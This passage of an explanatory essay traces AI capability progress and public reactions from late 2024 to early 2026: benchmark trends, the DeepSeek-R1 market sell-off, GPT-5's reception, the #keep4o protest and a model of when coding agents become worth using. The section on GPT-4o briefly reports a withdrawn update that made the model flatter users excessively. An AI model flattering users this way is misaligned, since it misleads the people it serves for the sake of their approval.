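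On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch suggests this may be because the test allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers had not focused on in their reinforcement learning. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a break.

#### When the change happened, and why

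The change is harder to date than to detect. Epoch's earlier analysis, which used data up to December 2025, fitted a line with one bend, placed at the date that best matched the data. In the best fit, the frontier rose 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and 15.5 points a year afterwards. The bent line outperformed a straight one in 80% to 90% of resampled datasets, depending on how heavily Epoch penalised the extra complexity. The 90% range for the speed-up was wide, from 1.3 to 3.1 times.

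April 2024 is five months before the first reasoning model, o1-preview, and the range for the date ends in August, also before its release. This may be a side effect of the method, which fits a line that can change slope but can't jump. If scores jumped in September, the best fit would start climbing faster some months earlier. The rate before the acceleration is higher here than in the later analysis, 8 points a year instead of 6, mainly because this analysis includes models from before GPT-4. Starting at GPT-4 leaves out the large gain it made over earlier models, which makes the later acceleration look sharper.

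Reasoning may not have been the whole cause. On METR's tasks, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Epoch counts as a non-reasoning model, had a time horizon of about 30 minutes, compared with 22 for o1-preview. Their error ranges overlap widely. Epoch acknowledges that the division between reasoning and non-reasoning models is untidy, because developers began using more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer at around the same time.

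### Why so few people noticed

Most of the measured improvement was in mathematics, science and programming, where a program or an answer key can check the result. Obsolete describes reasoning models' progress in these fields as rapid but "largely illegible" to people outside them, an argument its author had made earlier in Time magazine in January 2025. Those who did follow the field could be impressed. Obsolete calls OpenAI's December 2024 announcement of its second generation of reasoning models a "mini-GPT-4 moment", because the new model beat previous records by more than ten percentage points on some of the hardest tests.

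For everyone else, whose questions were mostly easy, it had become harder to notice that a new model was better. In a hypothetical case, only one in ten of a person's questions is hard enough to separate the new model from the old one, and the new model wins 90% of those. Overall, it gives the better answer 54% of the time, a gap of 28 Elo points. The person would have to compare about 600 pairs of answers to reliably tell that result from chance. A mathematician who asks only hard questions would see the new model win 90% of the time and might be convinced within an afternoon.

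By late 2024, people were also comparing new models with a better one than before. Those who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 had been using a model that got 30% of MMLU's questions wrong, but the model people now had usually answered everyday questions well enough.

Even if these numbers are accurate, they may overstate how much more useful the models became. Developers had deliberately trained their models on problems with checkable answers, and most benchmarks consist of such problems, so scores could rise much faster than general usefulness. Epoch itself warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work whose quality is harder to verify. The flat WeirdML trend fits this concern, but with so little early data it could also be due to chance.

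The sceptics also have some evidence from practical work. Obsolete rejects the idea that progress had stalled, but it cites two METR studies from 2025. In one, AI tools seemed to slow programmers down, even though the programmers thought the tools were helping. In the other, code that had passed automated tests still needed a lot of work before anyone could use it. The second result matters for the acceleration because several of the benchmarks behind it count code as correct if it passes automated tests. The models could still have been improving, since a stronger model may leave less work to do. But a programmer in early 2025 could see a model's scores rise steeply and still find, correctly, that it saved them no time.

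## 2025: alarm over DeepSeek-R1 and disappointment with GPT-5

Reactions to two releases in 2025 did not match the models' scores. In January, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model slightly weaker than one OpenAI already sold, and a week later technology shares fell sharply around the world. In August, OpenAI released GPT-5, which set a new record on the ECI, but much of the press took the release as a sign that AI progress was slowing.

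Epoch AI scores R1 at 139.7 and o1, whose full version OpenAI had released a month earlier, at 142.7. Their error ranges come close but do not overlap, so o1 was probably the better model. DeepSeek (2025) announced "performance on par with OpenAI-o1" in mathematics, programming and reasoning. R1 could have matched o1 on those tests and still trailed it across a wider set.

### What was new about R1

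Price was the most striking difference between R1 and o1. According to VentureBeat's *Open-source DeepSeek-R1 uses pure reinforcement learning to match OpenAI o1*, OpenAI charged developers $15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens for o1. DeepSeek charged $0.55 and $2.19 for R1, about 1/27 as much in each case.

DeepSeek also published R1's weights (the model's parameters) under a licence that let anyone download, change and sell the model. OpenAI kept o1's weights private. Users could also read R1's reasoning as it worked through a problem, which they could not do with o1.

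Anyone could use R1 for free on DeepSeek's website or phone app, while OpenAI reserved o1 for paying customers. Someone who had used only the free version of ChatGPT probably knew GPT-4o, whose November 2024 version scored 129.4 on the ECI. For that person, R1 was a gain of about ten points, although it did not advance the frontier.

In November 2024, DeepSeek had put a preview of R1 on the web that showed its reasoning and allowed 50 free messages a day. *Reasoning Revealed* describes the preview as comparable to o1-preview on several mathematics and problem-solving tests. It attracted little attention outside the field, so free access and visible reasoning had not been enough to cause alarm. However, the preview was weaker than the final R1, and DeepSeek had not yet released the weights or announced an API price.

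R1's Chinese origin added to the alarm. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 AI's "Sputnik moment", and President Trump called its release a "wake-up call" for American industry, according to the broadcaster DW. People who had assumed that Chinese companies were far behind had good reason to change their minds, because DeepSeek's best score had risen by 15 ECI points in less than nine months. But although the gap had narrowed, no Chinese model in Epoch's data passed o1 until July 2025, seven months after o1's release.

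### The sell-off and the downloads

On Monday 27 January, shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell by almost 17%. This cut the company's market value by $593 billion, the largest one-day loss for any company on Wall Street (Carew, Cooper and Banerjee, 2025, *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*, Reuters). The Nasdaq index fell 3.1%, and the main index of chipmakers fell 9.2%, its largest one-day fall since March 2020.

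The losses suggest that investors had changed their minds about the cost of AI more than about its abilities. Vertiv, which makes equipment for data centres, fell 29.9%, and the power company Vistra fell 28.3%. Microsoft and Alphabet (Google's parent company), which build AI into their products, fell only 2.1% and 4.2%. If good models needed fewer chips and less electricity, suppliers of both would sell less. Nvidia's share price had also risen 239% in 2023 and 171% in 2024, so it could fall a long way if investors began to doubt future demand.

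Much of the talk about cost rested on DeepSeek's statement that it had spent less than $6 million on training. That figure came from a December paper about DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, and excluded the cost of earlier research and experiments. In *GPT-5*, the blogger thezvi lists this misunderstanding first among the reasons people overrated R1, along with the app's clean design, the visible reasoning, the unfamiliar style of the answers and good timing.

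When investors sold on 27 January, they had known R1's price and scores for a week and the training cost for about a month. The app's popularity was the new development. Appfigures' *DeepSeek Crossed a Million Downloads and is About to Challenge ChatGPT* (2025) estimated just over a million downloads by 24 January, two weeks after the app's launch. The app reached first place on Apple's App Store on 26 January and later topped the download charts in 140 markets, according to a Bloomberg report in Gulf News, *DeepSeek app holds top global spot in downloads, led by India*.

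Sensor Tower, an analytics firm cited in the same report, estimated that DeepSeek's app had 16 million downloads in its first 18 days, compared with 9 million for ChatGPT's. If the two firms' estimates are comparable, more than nine in ten of DeepSeek's downloads came in the few days around the sell-off. The comparison favors DeepSeek because OpenAI launched its phone app almost six months after the ChatGPT website, and at first only for iPhones in the United States.

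Discussion of DeepSeek also surged on Reddit, but its tone worsened. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, compared posts from equal periods before and after each major release, using a language model to classify their sentiment. Posts about DeepSeek alone rose from 119 to 2,253. The positive share fell by 8.1 percentage points and the negative share rose by 16.0, the worst change for any release they studied. Many of the complaints were about errors and downtime, from people who wanted to use R1 and couldn't get in, so the sentiment is a poor measure of how capable they thought it was.

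DeepSeek quickly lost momentum, which Appfigures' *ChatGPT's Revenue Thrives in the Face of Free Opposition from DeepSeek* attributes to controversies and unstable servers. Appfigures estimates that the ChatGPT app's net revenue rose 22% in January, to $67 million.

### The reviews of GPT-5

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) called the new model "a significant leap in intelligence over all our previous models". Epoch sets the ECI scale so that GPT-5 scores 150. The previous record holder, OpenAI's o3-pro, scores 147.5, with a range extending to 151.3, so even GPT-5's lead is uncertain.

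According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". The New Yorker asked, "What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?" and the Financial Times asked whether AI was "hitting a wall". Many people formed an opinion without trying the model. In *Notes and updates on GPT-5*, a forum user recalls seeing mostly disappointment on social media before getting access to the model. An AI policy specialist quoted by thezvi said that people in Washington who barely used AI were asking what would happen "now that GPT-5 is a failure".

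The forecaster Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, judged the model an incremental step on benchmarks and "meh" for experts, but a big improvement for ordinary users. GPT-5 scored below Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 in Epoch's run of SWE-bench Verified, a test of real programming problems, and did not beat xAI's Grok 4 on ARC-AGI. Daniel Litt, a mathematician who tests models, found no noticeable improvement for mathematical work.

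But Wildeford did not think progress had slowed. He had predicted from past trends that METR would measure a time horizon of 2 hours 54 minutes for GPT-5, with a 90% range from 1.4 to 4.4 hours. METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes. Epoch's ECI trend line also passes almost exactly through GPT-5, at 150.1, but the data Epoch fitted it to included GPT-5 and later models. Wildeford's forecast is better evidence because he made it in advance.

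Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, defended GPT-5 in Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress*. The model came first in every category on Chatbot Arena, by then renamed LMArena, and first on a composite of benchmarks from the firm Artificial Analysis. It also cost less than Anthropic's mid-range model. Lambert thought that almost everyone who used ChatGPT would be happy with the upgrade, and that OpenAI had created the disappointment by promising too much. But he called GPT-5 a solid step on the existing trend, "nothing like a step change".

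### Comparing GPT generations

Part of the case for a slowdown was that GPT-5 had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. New Scientist made this claim, and when Obsolete asked which benchmarks supported it, the reporter named MMLU and HumanEval. On MMLU, GPT-3 scored 44% and GPT-4 scored 86%, while GPT-5 added only a few points. On HumanEval, the three models scored 0%, 67% and 93%, respectively. Both tests were bound to show a smaller second gain because scores can't exceed 100%. On MMLU, GPT-4 gained 42 points, which left GPT-5 at most 14 to gain.

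Epoch AI tried to avoid this problem by using different benchmarks for each generation. To capture what it called "perceived progress", it looked for tests that people in AI had cited widely at the time and on which the older model had scored poorly. It found dramatic improvements for both GPT-4 and GPT-5. Choosing tests this way leaves the newer model plenty of room to improve. The results are good evidence that both gains looked large on the tests people were following, but not that the gains were equal.

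Epoch could not find scores for the original GPT-4 on three of the tests, so it used a June 2023 version for two and GPT-4 Turbo, from April 2024, for the third. It described the resulting gains as a loose lower bound because the later versions should have been stronger. That may not be true of the June version, which scores 121.9 on Epoch's own index, compared with 126.2 for the original, although their error ranges overlap. Epoch also acknowledged that its choice of benchmarks was subjective and that it had counted raw percentage points, which treats a rise from 50% to 55% the same as one from 90% to 95%.

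METR's time horizon allows a more direct comparison, because it puts all three models on one scale. GPT-4's horizon was 36 times as long as GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times as long as GPT-4's. The second gain looks smaller, but it also took less time:

| Generations compared | Growth in time horizon | Doublings | Months between releases | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 36-fold | 5.2 | 34 | 6.6 |
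| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 25-fold | 4.6 | 29 | 6.2 |

On these figures, progress was slightly faster in the later period. The difference is too small to mean much, because METR's range for GPT-5's horizon is 1 to 4.5 hours. Even if GPT-4's horizon were known exactly, GPT-5's could be from 11 to 49 times as long.

### The arithmetic of frequent releases

The ECI record rose by 23.8 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Nine other models, including three from Anthropic and Google, held the record in between, so the rise came in ten steps averaging 2.4 points. GPT-5's step of 2.5 points was the third largest, after those of o1-mini and o1, the reasoning models that had sped up measured progress in late 2024.

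If capability rises at a steady rate, the size of each step depends on how long people have waited for it:

step = yearly rate × years since the last record

The frontier for reasoning models has risen by about 14 points a year, and GPT-5 came out 58 days after o3-pro. At that rate, the expected gain was 2.2 points, close to the actual one. If no company had released a model in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, GPT-5 would have raised the frontier by almost 24 points at once.

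The size of the jump also depended on which model a person had used last. The last column below applies the ECI formula to a test like ARC-AGI, on which GPT-5's expected score is 72%.

| Last model used | ECI | GPT-5's lead | That model's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126.2 | 23.8 | 2% |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 129.4 | 20.6 | 3% |
| o1 (December 2024) | 142.7 | 7.3 | 36% |
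| o3-pro (June 2025) | 147.5 | 2.5 | 61% |

A subscriber switching from o3-pro to GPT-5 would have seen it solve about one more problem in nine, while someone switching from GPT-4o would have gone from a model that solved almost none of the problems to one that solved most. Reviewers were usually in the subscriber's position, because they have to keep up with new models to write about AI.

### What ChatGPT users received

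Most people who switched from GPT-4o did not get the whole 21-point gain. GPT-5 in ChatGPT was a system of several models, and a program called a router sent most questions to a fast model and hard ones to a slower reasoning model. Paying users could select the reasoning model themselves. Free users, who made up 98% of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users by Wildeford's estimate, depended on the router unless they knew to ask GPT-5 to think hard.

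OpenAI said at launch that full reasoning might take a few days to reach free users, and it seemed to Wildeford that the free version did no extended thinking. Free users who reached their usage limit got GPT-5 mini, which scores 145.9 on the ECI. That score and GPT-5's 150 are both for models given time to reason.

Epoch has no separate score for the fast model. Willison (2025) quotes Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about using AI, saying that people who asked GPT-5 a question "sometimes get the best available AI" and sometimes one of the worst. Mollick pointed out that GPT-5 ranked first on Artificial Analysis's index at its highest reasoning setting, but below OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 at its lowest. GPT-4.1 has an ECI of 137.5, so if the same order held on the ECI, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning would score at most 8 points above GPT-4o. This estimate is rough because the two indexes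 differ and the lowest setting for developers was not exactly the fast model in ChatGPT.

Some of GPT-5's improvement, like GPT-4's, was in factual accuracy, where users easily miss gains. OpenAI reported that, with web search on, GPT-5's answers were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error.

Faults in the launch added to the disappointment. Lambert noted that OpenAI had mislabelled many of its charts and that its live demonstrations had bugs. According to thezvi, the router was broken at first and users ran into tight limits. OpenAI also removed the older models from ChatGPT without warning, so people couldn't go back to them while the company fixed the problems.

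### The protest over GPT-4o

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when GPT-5 replaced it, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). Within hours, users were demanding GPT-4o back under the hashtag #keep4o. OpenAI restored it for paying users within days, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o, for example as a friend or a source of comfort, and in 13% the writer reported depending on it for work. One user wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter." The posts contain people's reasons for protesting, but they came from only 381 accounts, so they can't be used to estimate how many of ChatGPT's users felt the same way.

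Some of what the protesters missed was GPT-4o's agreeableness, which OpenAI had deliberately reduced in GPT-5 after withdrawing an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users excessively. In OpenAI's tests, the share of flattering replies fell from 14.5% to below 6%. The company acknowledged in the launch post that such changes can make users less satisfied. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) contrasts the software engineering scores that OpenAI emphasised with users' complaints that GPT-5 had forgotten their rapport.

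Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested the complaint that newer models lacked empathy. They sent the same scripted messages, about subjects such as grief, panic and loneliness, to GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5 mini. An automated judge gave all three average empathy scores between 8.73 and 8.83 out of 10. GPT-5 mini was better at recognising a crisis but worse at avoiding advice best left to professionals.

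This does not prove the users wrong. Keeman and Keeman did not test the full GPT-5, and scores so close to the maximum leave little room to detect a difference. A script also can't reproduce a relationship that someone has built over months. Some of the complaints were about ability. Users in Lai's sample said GPT-5 was less creative and had broken their working methods, and a commenter in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) found it better at some tasks and worse at others. The ECI covers little creative writing, so it can't be used to judge whether they were right.

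The Reddit data show more clearly that a higher score did little to improve users' opinions. After GPT-5's release, the negative share of posts about OpenAI's models rose by 10.3 percentage points and the positive share fell by 3.5. Sentiment partly recovered after OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November, although its ECI of 149.6 was no higher than GPT-5's. Rahimzadeh and colleagues attribute the recovery mainly to less anger about lost features and unreliability, and they found little new enthusiasm. Some of that anger would probably have faded even without GPT-5.1, since OpenAI had already brought back GPT-4o.

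### Why a record score disappointed

Frequent releases explain why GPT-5 looked like a small advance to people who had been using o3, but not why this release in particular prompted articles about AI hitting a wall. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had raised the record by only 2.0 points in March, yet the positive share of Reddit posts about Google's models rose by 3.7 percentage points. Anthropic's Claude 4 models had the best reception in the Reddit study, though they set no record. The stronger of them scored 1.2 points above Anthropic's previous best, but Anthropic made its coding agent, Claude Code, generally available at the same time, and users had an immediate use for it.

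GPT-5's name and OpenAI's promises account for much of the difference. GPT-3 and GPT-4 had each been a major advance, so people expected another from GPT-5. Understanding AI argues that OpenAI should have given the name to o1, which scored 16 points above GPT-4 and was the first of a new kind of model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in February that GPT-5 would combine the company's existing technology, including o3, into one system. That accurately described a modest step, but he also made claims that Obsolete calls overhyped, such as that the new model had scared him.

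GPT-5 also had limits, partly because OpenAI had chosen to make it cheap. Altman said the company could have built another giant model but lacked the chips to serve everyone who would want it. Some experts also had a sound reason to be disappointed, because OpenAI's demonstration of o3 in December 2024 had made it seem possible that reasoning models would improve extremely fast during 2025. Wildeford took GPT-5 as strong evidence against that.

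The evidence did not support the larger claim that progress had stalled. GPT-5 was on trend when it came out, and by 11 December 2025 GPT-5.2 Pro had raised the ECI record to 155.1, five points above where it stood four months earlier.

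## November 2025 to early 2026: coding agents become worth using

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025. It scored 150.0 on the ECI, the same as GPT-5, which much of the press had called a disappointment. Yet within weeks, experienced programmers were writing that their work had permanently changed. They mostly used Opus 4.5 in coding agents, which let a model read, write and run code over many steps.

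### Programmers' accounts

On 4 January 2026, Willison (2026) wrote that Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 felt like an inflection point. He thought the models had improved only incrementally but had crossed "an invisible capability line", so that many harder coding problems could suddenly be solved. Willison (2026) also collected a post by Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, who wrote that "coding agents basically didn't work before December and basically work since", though with "a number of asterisks".

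Paul Ford, a writer who used to run a software company, wrote in the New York Times that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had suddenly become much better in November. He said earlier tools had been "halting and clumsy", but now the agent could work for an hour and produce a whole website that was flawed but credible. Max Woolf, a sceptic about coding agents, tried to make the new models fail by giving them tasks that would have taken him months, but they kept succeeding. He thought Opus 4.5 and its successors were ten times better than models only months older. By the time he wrote this in late February, he was using Opus 4.6, which scores another five points higher on the ECI.

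Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Claude Code Hits Different*, compared using Claude Code to trying ChatGPT for the first time. Fowler's *November Inflection* (2026) quotes the programmer Adam Tornhill, who stopped writing code by hand in late 2025 after almost four decades. He recognized the turning point only in retrospect.

### What the tests showed

SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0 are the two programming benchmarks closest to what these people were doing. In Terminal-Bench, an agent carries out tasks by typing commands into a computer.

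| Model | Release date | ECI | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September | 146.9 | 77.2% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November | 153.1 | 76.2% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November | – | 77.9% | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November | 150.0 | 80.9% | 59.3% |

Opus 4.5 scored highest on both programming tests, but only 3.0 and 1.2 percentage points above a model released five days earlier. Its gain over Sonnet 4.5 depends on how the testers ran the models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* reports a gain of 4.3 points on SWE-bench Verified at the highest effort setting, slightly more than the difference in the table. On Terminal-Bench, Willison had seen a score of 42.8% for Sonnet 4.5 a few days earlier, which would make the gain 16.5 points instead of 9.3.

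Opus 4.5 was three points behind Gemini 3 Pro on the ECI, but the index may underrate it for programming. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a second, much smaller pattern in benchmark results after general capability. Models that score high on this second pattern tend to be good at agentic tasks and weaker at vision and perhaps mathematics. The pattern was only borderline significant, but if it is real, a single index gives too little weight to the abilities programmers rely on most.

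The frontier as a whole also advanced unevenly that autumn. The record score in Epoch AI's data rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-5's release in August and mid-November, then by 4.8 points in about three weeks with Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro. Progress over the full four months was close to the usual rate of 14 points a year. The scores therefore reflect some of the suddenness people felt, though Opus 4.5 itself set no record.

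METR's time horizons show a larger difference between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. These are the estimates METR first published:

| Model | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 hours 42 minutes | 32 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes |

METR estimated that Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was about twice as long as GPT-5's, although the two models have the same ECI. The Opus 4.5 estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% range from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, because METR had too few long tasks. METR had described GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as on trend. In August, the forum user tdko had predicted from GPT-5's horizons that it would be the biggest model release of the year.

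The 80% horizon barely changed. Opus 4.5 did unusually well on METR's longer tasks, which raised its 50% horizon, but it was no more reliable on short ones. The results therefore showed little improvement for anyone who needs an agent to succeed four times out of five. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that METR has since added more tasks and corrected a calculation error, so the current figures may differ.

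### The usefulness threshold

A small improvement can matter a lot if it makes an agent reliable enough to be worth using. Suppose a task has 20 steps, the agent must get every one right, and a mistake at one step makes mistakes at the others neither more nor less likely. If the agent gets each step right 95% of the time, it completes the task with this probability:

P = 0.95²⁰ = 36%

At 98% per step, P is 67%. An improvement of three percentage points per step nearly doubles the success rate.

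Whether to give the agent the task also depends on what success and failure cost. Suppose a successful result saves the programmer 60 minutes of work. Checking the result takes 15 minutes either way, and a failure costs another 30 minutes of cleaning up. The average gain in minutes is then:

gain = 60P − 15 − 30(1 − P) = 90P − 45

| Success per step | Success on the whole task | Average gain from delegating |
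|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | −13 minutes |
| 96% | 44% | −5 minutes |
| 97% | 54% | +4 minutes |
| 98% | 67% | +15 minutes |
| 99% | 82% | +29 minutes |

Delegating starts to pay when P reaches 50%, which requires about 96.6% success per step. This is the usefulness threshold for this programmer and task. If S is the time a success saves, C the time spent checking and F the extra cost of failure, the threshold is:

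P* = (C + F) / (S + F)

Users therefore need different success rates from the same agent. If a failure wastes three hours instead of 30 minutes, because the bug reaches customers, the agent must succeed 81% of the time to be worth using. If a failure still wastes 30 minutes but better tools cut checking from 15 minutes to 5, a success rate of 39% is enough.

The average gain from delegating rises steadily through the threshold, from a small loss to a small gain. Behaviour can still change abruptly, because programmers have no reason to delegate a type of task until doing so saves them time on average, and then they have a reason to delegate every task of that type. The range of tasks worth delegating also grows quickly as the success rate per step rises. If the time a programmer spends on delegating grows in proportion to the length of the task, the threshold stays at a 50% chance of success,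 and the longest task worth delegating has 13 steps at 95% success per step, 34 at 98% and 68 at 99%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive the general formula for the longest task that a model completes with success rate s, when it gets each step right with probability p:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

They use it to argue that short tests can give a false impression of slowing progress. Once a model gets nearly every step right, its score on a one-step test has little room to rise, but each time its error rate halves, the length of task it can complete doubles. Time horizons can therefore keep doubling steadily, as METR has measured, even as the gains per step shrink.

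#### Whether the measured gain was large enough

Going from 95% to 98% removes 60% of the errors per step. The benchmarks suggest that Opus 4.5 improved by less than that. If the same formula applied to whole-task scores, Opus 4.5 made about 18% fewer errors per step than Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified and 25% fewer on Terminal-Bench. Its 50% time horizon doubled relative to GPT-5's, which implies about 53% fewer errors per step, but the change in the 80% horizon implies only 7% fewer. Anthropic's launch post quotes a customer who reported 50% to 75% fewer errors in using tools and building software, but Anthropic chose which customers to quote.

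Cutting the error rate per step by 25% would raise an agent's success rate per step from 96% to 97%. In the table, that turns a loss of five minutes into a gain of four. An improvement of this size would cross the threshold only for tasks that were already close to it.

An improvement of that size would also be hard to notice at first. A programmer would have to give each model about 370 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 44% and 54%. Willison's first experience with Opus 4.5, six weeks before he wrote about an invisible line, fits this. *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (Willison, 2025) describes a weekend of substantial programming with a preview of the model. When the preview expired with work still to do, Willison went back to Sonnet 4.5 and "kept on working at the same pace". He could not name a task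 that only the new model could do, and regretted that he had stopped collecting tasks that existing models could not do.

### Correlated errors and repairs

The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that one error ruins the whole task. Neither is quite true of real agents.

At the same average accuracy per step, an agent completes more tasks if its errors are concentrated in some of them. Suppose an agent gets 90% of steps right on half of its tasks and every step right on the other half. Its average is 95% per step, but it completes 56% of 20-step tasks, compared with 36% if errors were spread evenly. If it improves to 96% on the difficult half, its average rises to 98% and it completes 72%. In this case, delegating is worthwhile both before and after the improvement, so the agent does not cross a threshold at which it becomes worth using.

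METR's data suggest that agents' failures cluster by task. METR reports that GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, and never solved another third. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites an analysis of METR's repeated attempts at the same task. All the attempts had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent.

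This makes an agent more useful to someone who knows it well. If it succeeds on a random half of tasks, a programmer with the times given above gains nothing on average. If it always succeeds on one half and always fails on the other, the programmer can learn to delegate only the first half and gain 45 minutes on each task. Some of the improvement people noticed over the winter could have come from learning what to delegate rather than from a change in the model.

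Researchers disagree about how the risk of failure changes during a long task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, where a task's length is the time a person would take to do it. Doubling the length then squares the success rate, so an agent that completes half of one-hour tasks completes a quarter of two-hour tasks. If the risk is constant, an agent's 80% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time) should be about a third of its 50% horizon, but for Opus 4.5 it was less than a tenth.

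In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord later withdrew the idea and concluded that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. Zhao proves that METR's success curves can't establish this either, because the same curve could come from a constant risk within each task, with some tasks riskier than others. Zhao also ran four experiments on two open reasoning models and found that when a task had twice as many steps, the models did worse even on the steps it shared with the shorter version. Accuracy on short tasks may therefore overstate how well a model will do on long ones.

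Errors can also cause further errors. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as the words came up one at a time. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but within 15 turns even the best open model tested had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the conversation, the models made more mistakes afterwards. Larger models had the same weakness, but recent reasoning models did not.

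Repairing mistakes has the opposite effect. If an agent that is right 95% of the time at each step also finds and fixes half of its mistakes, its effective accuracy is 97.5% and it completes 60% of the 20-step tasks. It crosses the threshold without getting better at the individual steps. Coding agents can often do this because they can run the program and see whether it works. Karpathy may partly have meant this when he praised the new models' "tenacity".

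### All-or-nothing scoring

The same mathematics is central to an older debate about sudden abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo) argued that the jumps usually came from the researchers' choice of scoring rule.

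If a model adding two four-digit numbers gets each token of the answer right with probability p, it gets all L tokens right with probability of about p to the power L. When only perfect answers count, the score stays near zero until p is high, then climbs steeply. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the GPT-3 family's answers by counting the wrong tokens, and the sudden rise became a steady one. They also wrote more test questions and found that small models that had seemed unable to do the arithmetic did slightly better than chance.

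In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match and the other only for choosing the right option. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that errors on different tokens aren't independent, but found that treating them as independent reproduced the published results well.

Their argument does not explain every jump. Quanta Magazine (2024) reported that other scientists still thought some emergence was real. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored two exams by the probability that models gave to the right answer, which can rise gradually. It still found a tipping point, once the models' error in predicting their training text fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared small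 models that differed only in their random starting point. Even when scored on a continuous scale, the models fell into separate better and worse clusters. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that scoring explains some reported cases and that others are genuine.

Coding agents could cross the usefulness threshold through steady improvement on each step of a task, without a sudden change in the model, if users accept only complete results. A sudden change in Opus 4.5 can't be ruled out, because its published programming scores are for whole tasks and provide little evidence about individual steps.

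An all-or-nothing score can mislead about how a model improved and still be the right score for a user, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong and a payment program that charges only most customers correctly is unusable. A smoother score, such as the number of wrong tokens, is better for forecasting because it shows progress while the success rate is still close to zero.

Partial credit is the better measure for users who can easily correct mistakes. Suppose the programmer in the example can keep the agent's work and fix each error in 30 minutes. If the agent gets each step right 95% of the time, a 20-step task contains one error on average, and delegating saves 15 minutes. At 98%, it contains 0.4 errors, and delegating saves 33 minutes. This programmer would already have found the weaker agent useful and would call the new one a solid improvement. A colleague who has to discard faulty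 work might say that agents had only just started working.

### Other explanations for the timing

The threshold account explains why a modest gain could matter, but not why so many people noticed within the same few weeks, since they had different tasks and therefore different thresholds. Several other changes happened at about the same time.

#### The product

Anthropic updated Claude Code on the day it released Opus 4.5. A planning feature now asked the user questions before writing a plan that the user could edit, and a desktop version could run several sessions at once. Better plans could reduce both failures and the time spent checking, which would lower the threshold at which agents become worth using.

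The improvement Lambert noticed came weeks after the model's release, so he suspected that the product had changed. He wrote that a small change to Claude Code might have produced large gains, "real (or perceived)". The updates in Anthropic's launch post came out with the model and can't explain the delay, so his theory requires a later change, which he could not identify.

Claude Code also can't be the whole explanation, because people noticed an improvement in OpenAI's agent too. In December, Willison used GPT-5.2 in OpenAI's Codex to translate a Python library for reading web pages into JavaScript. The translation took four and a half hours and went better than he expected. He and Fowler both date GPT-5.2 to November, but OpenAI released it on 11 December, which better fits the month Karpathy chose.

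#### The price

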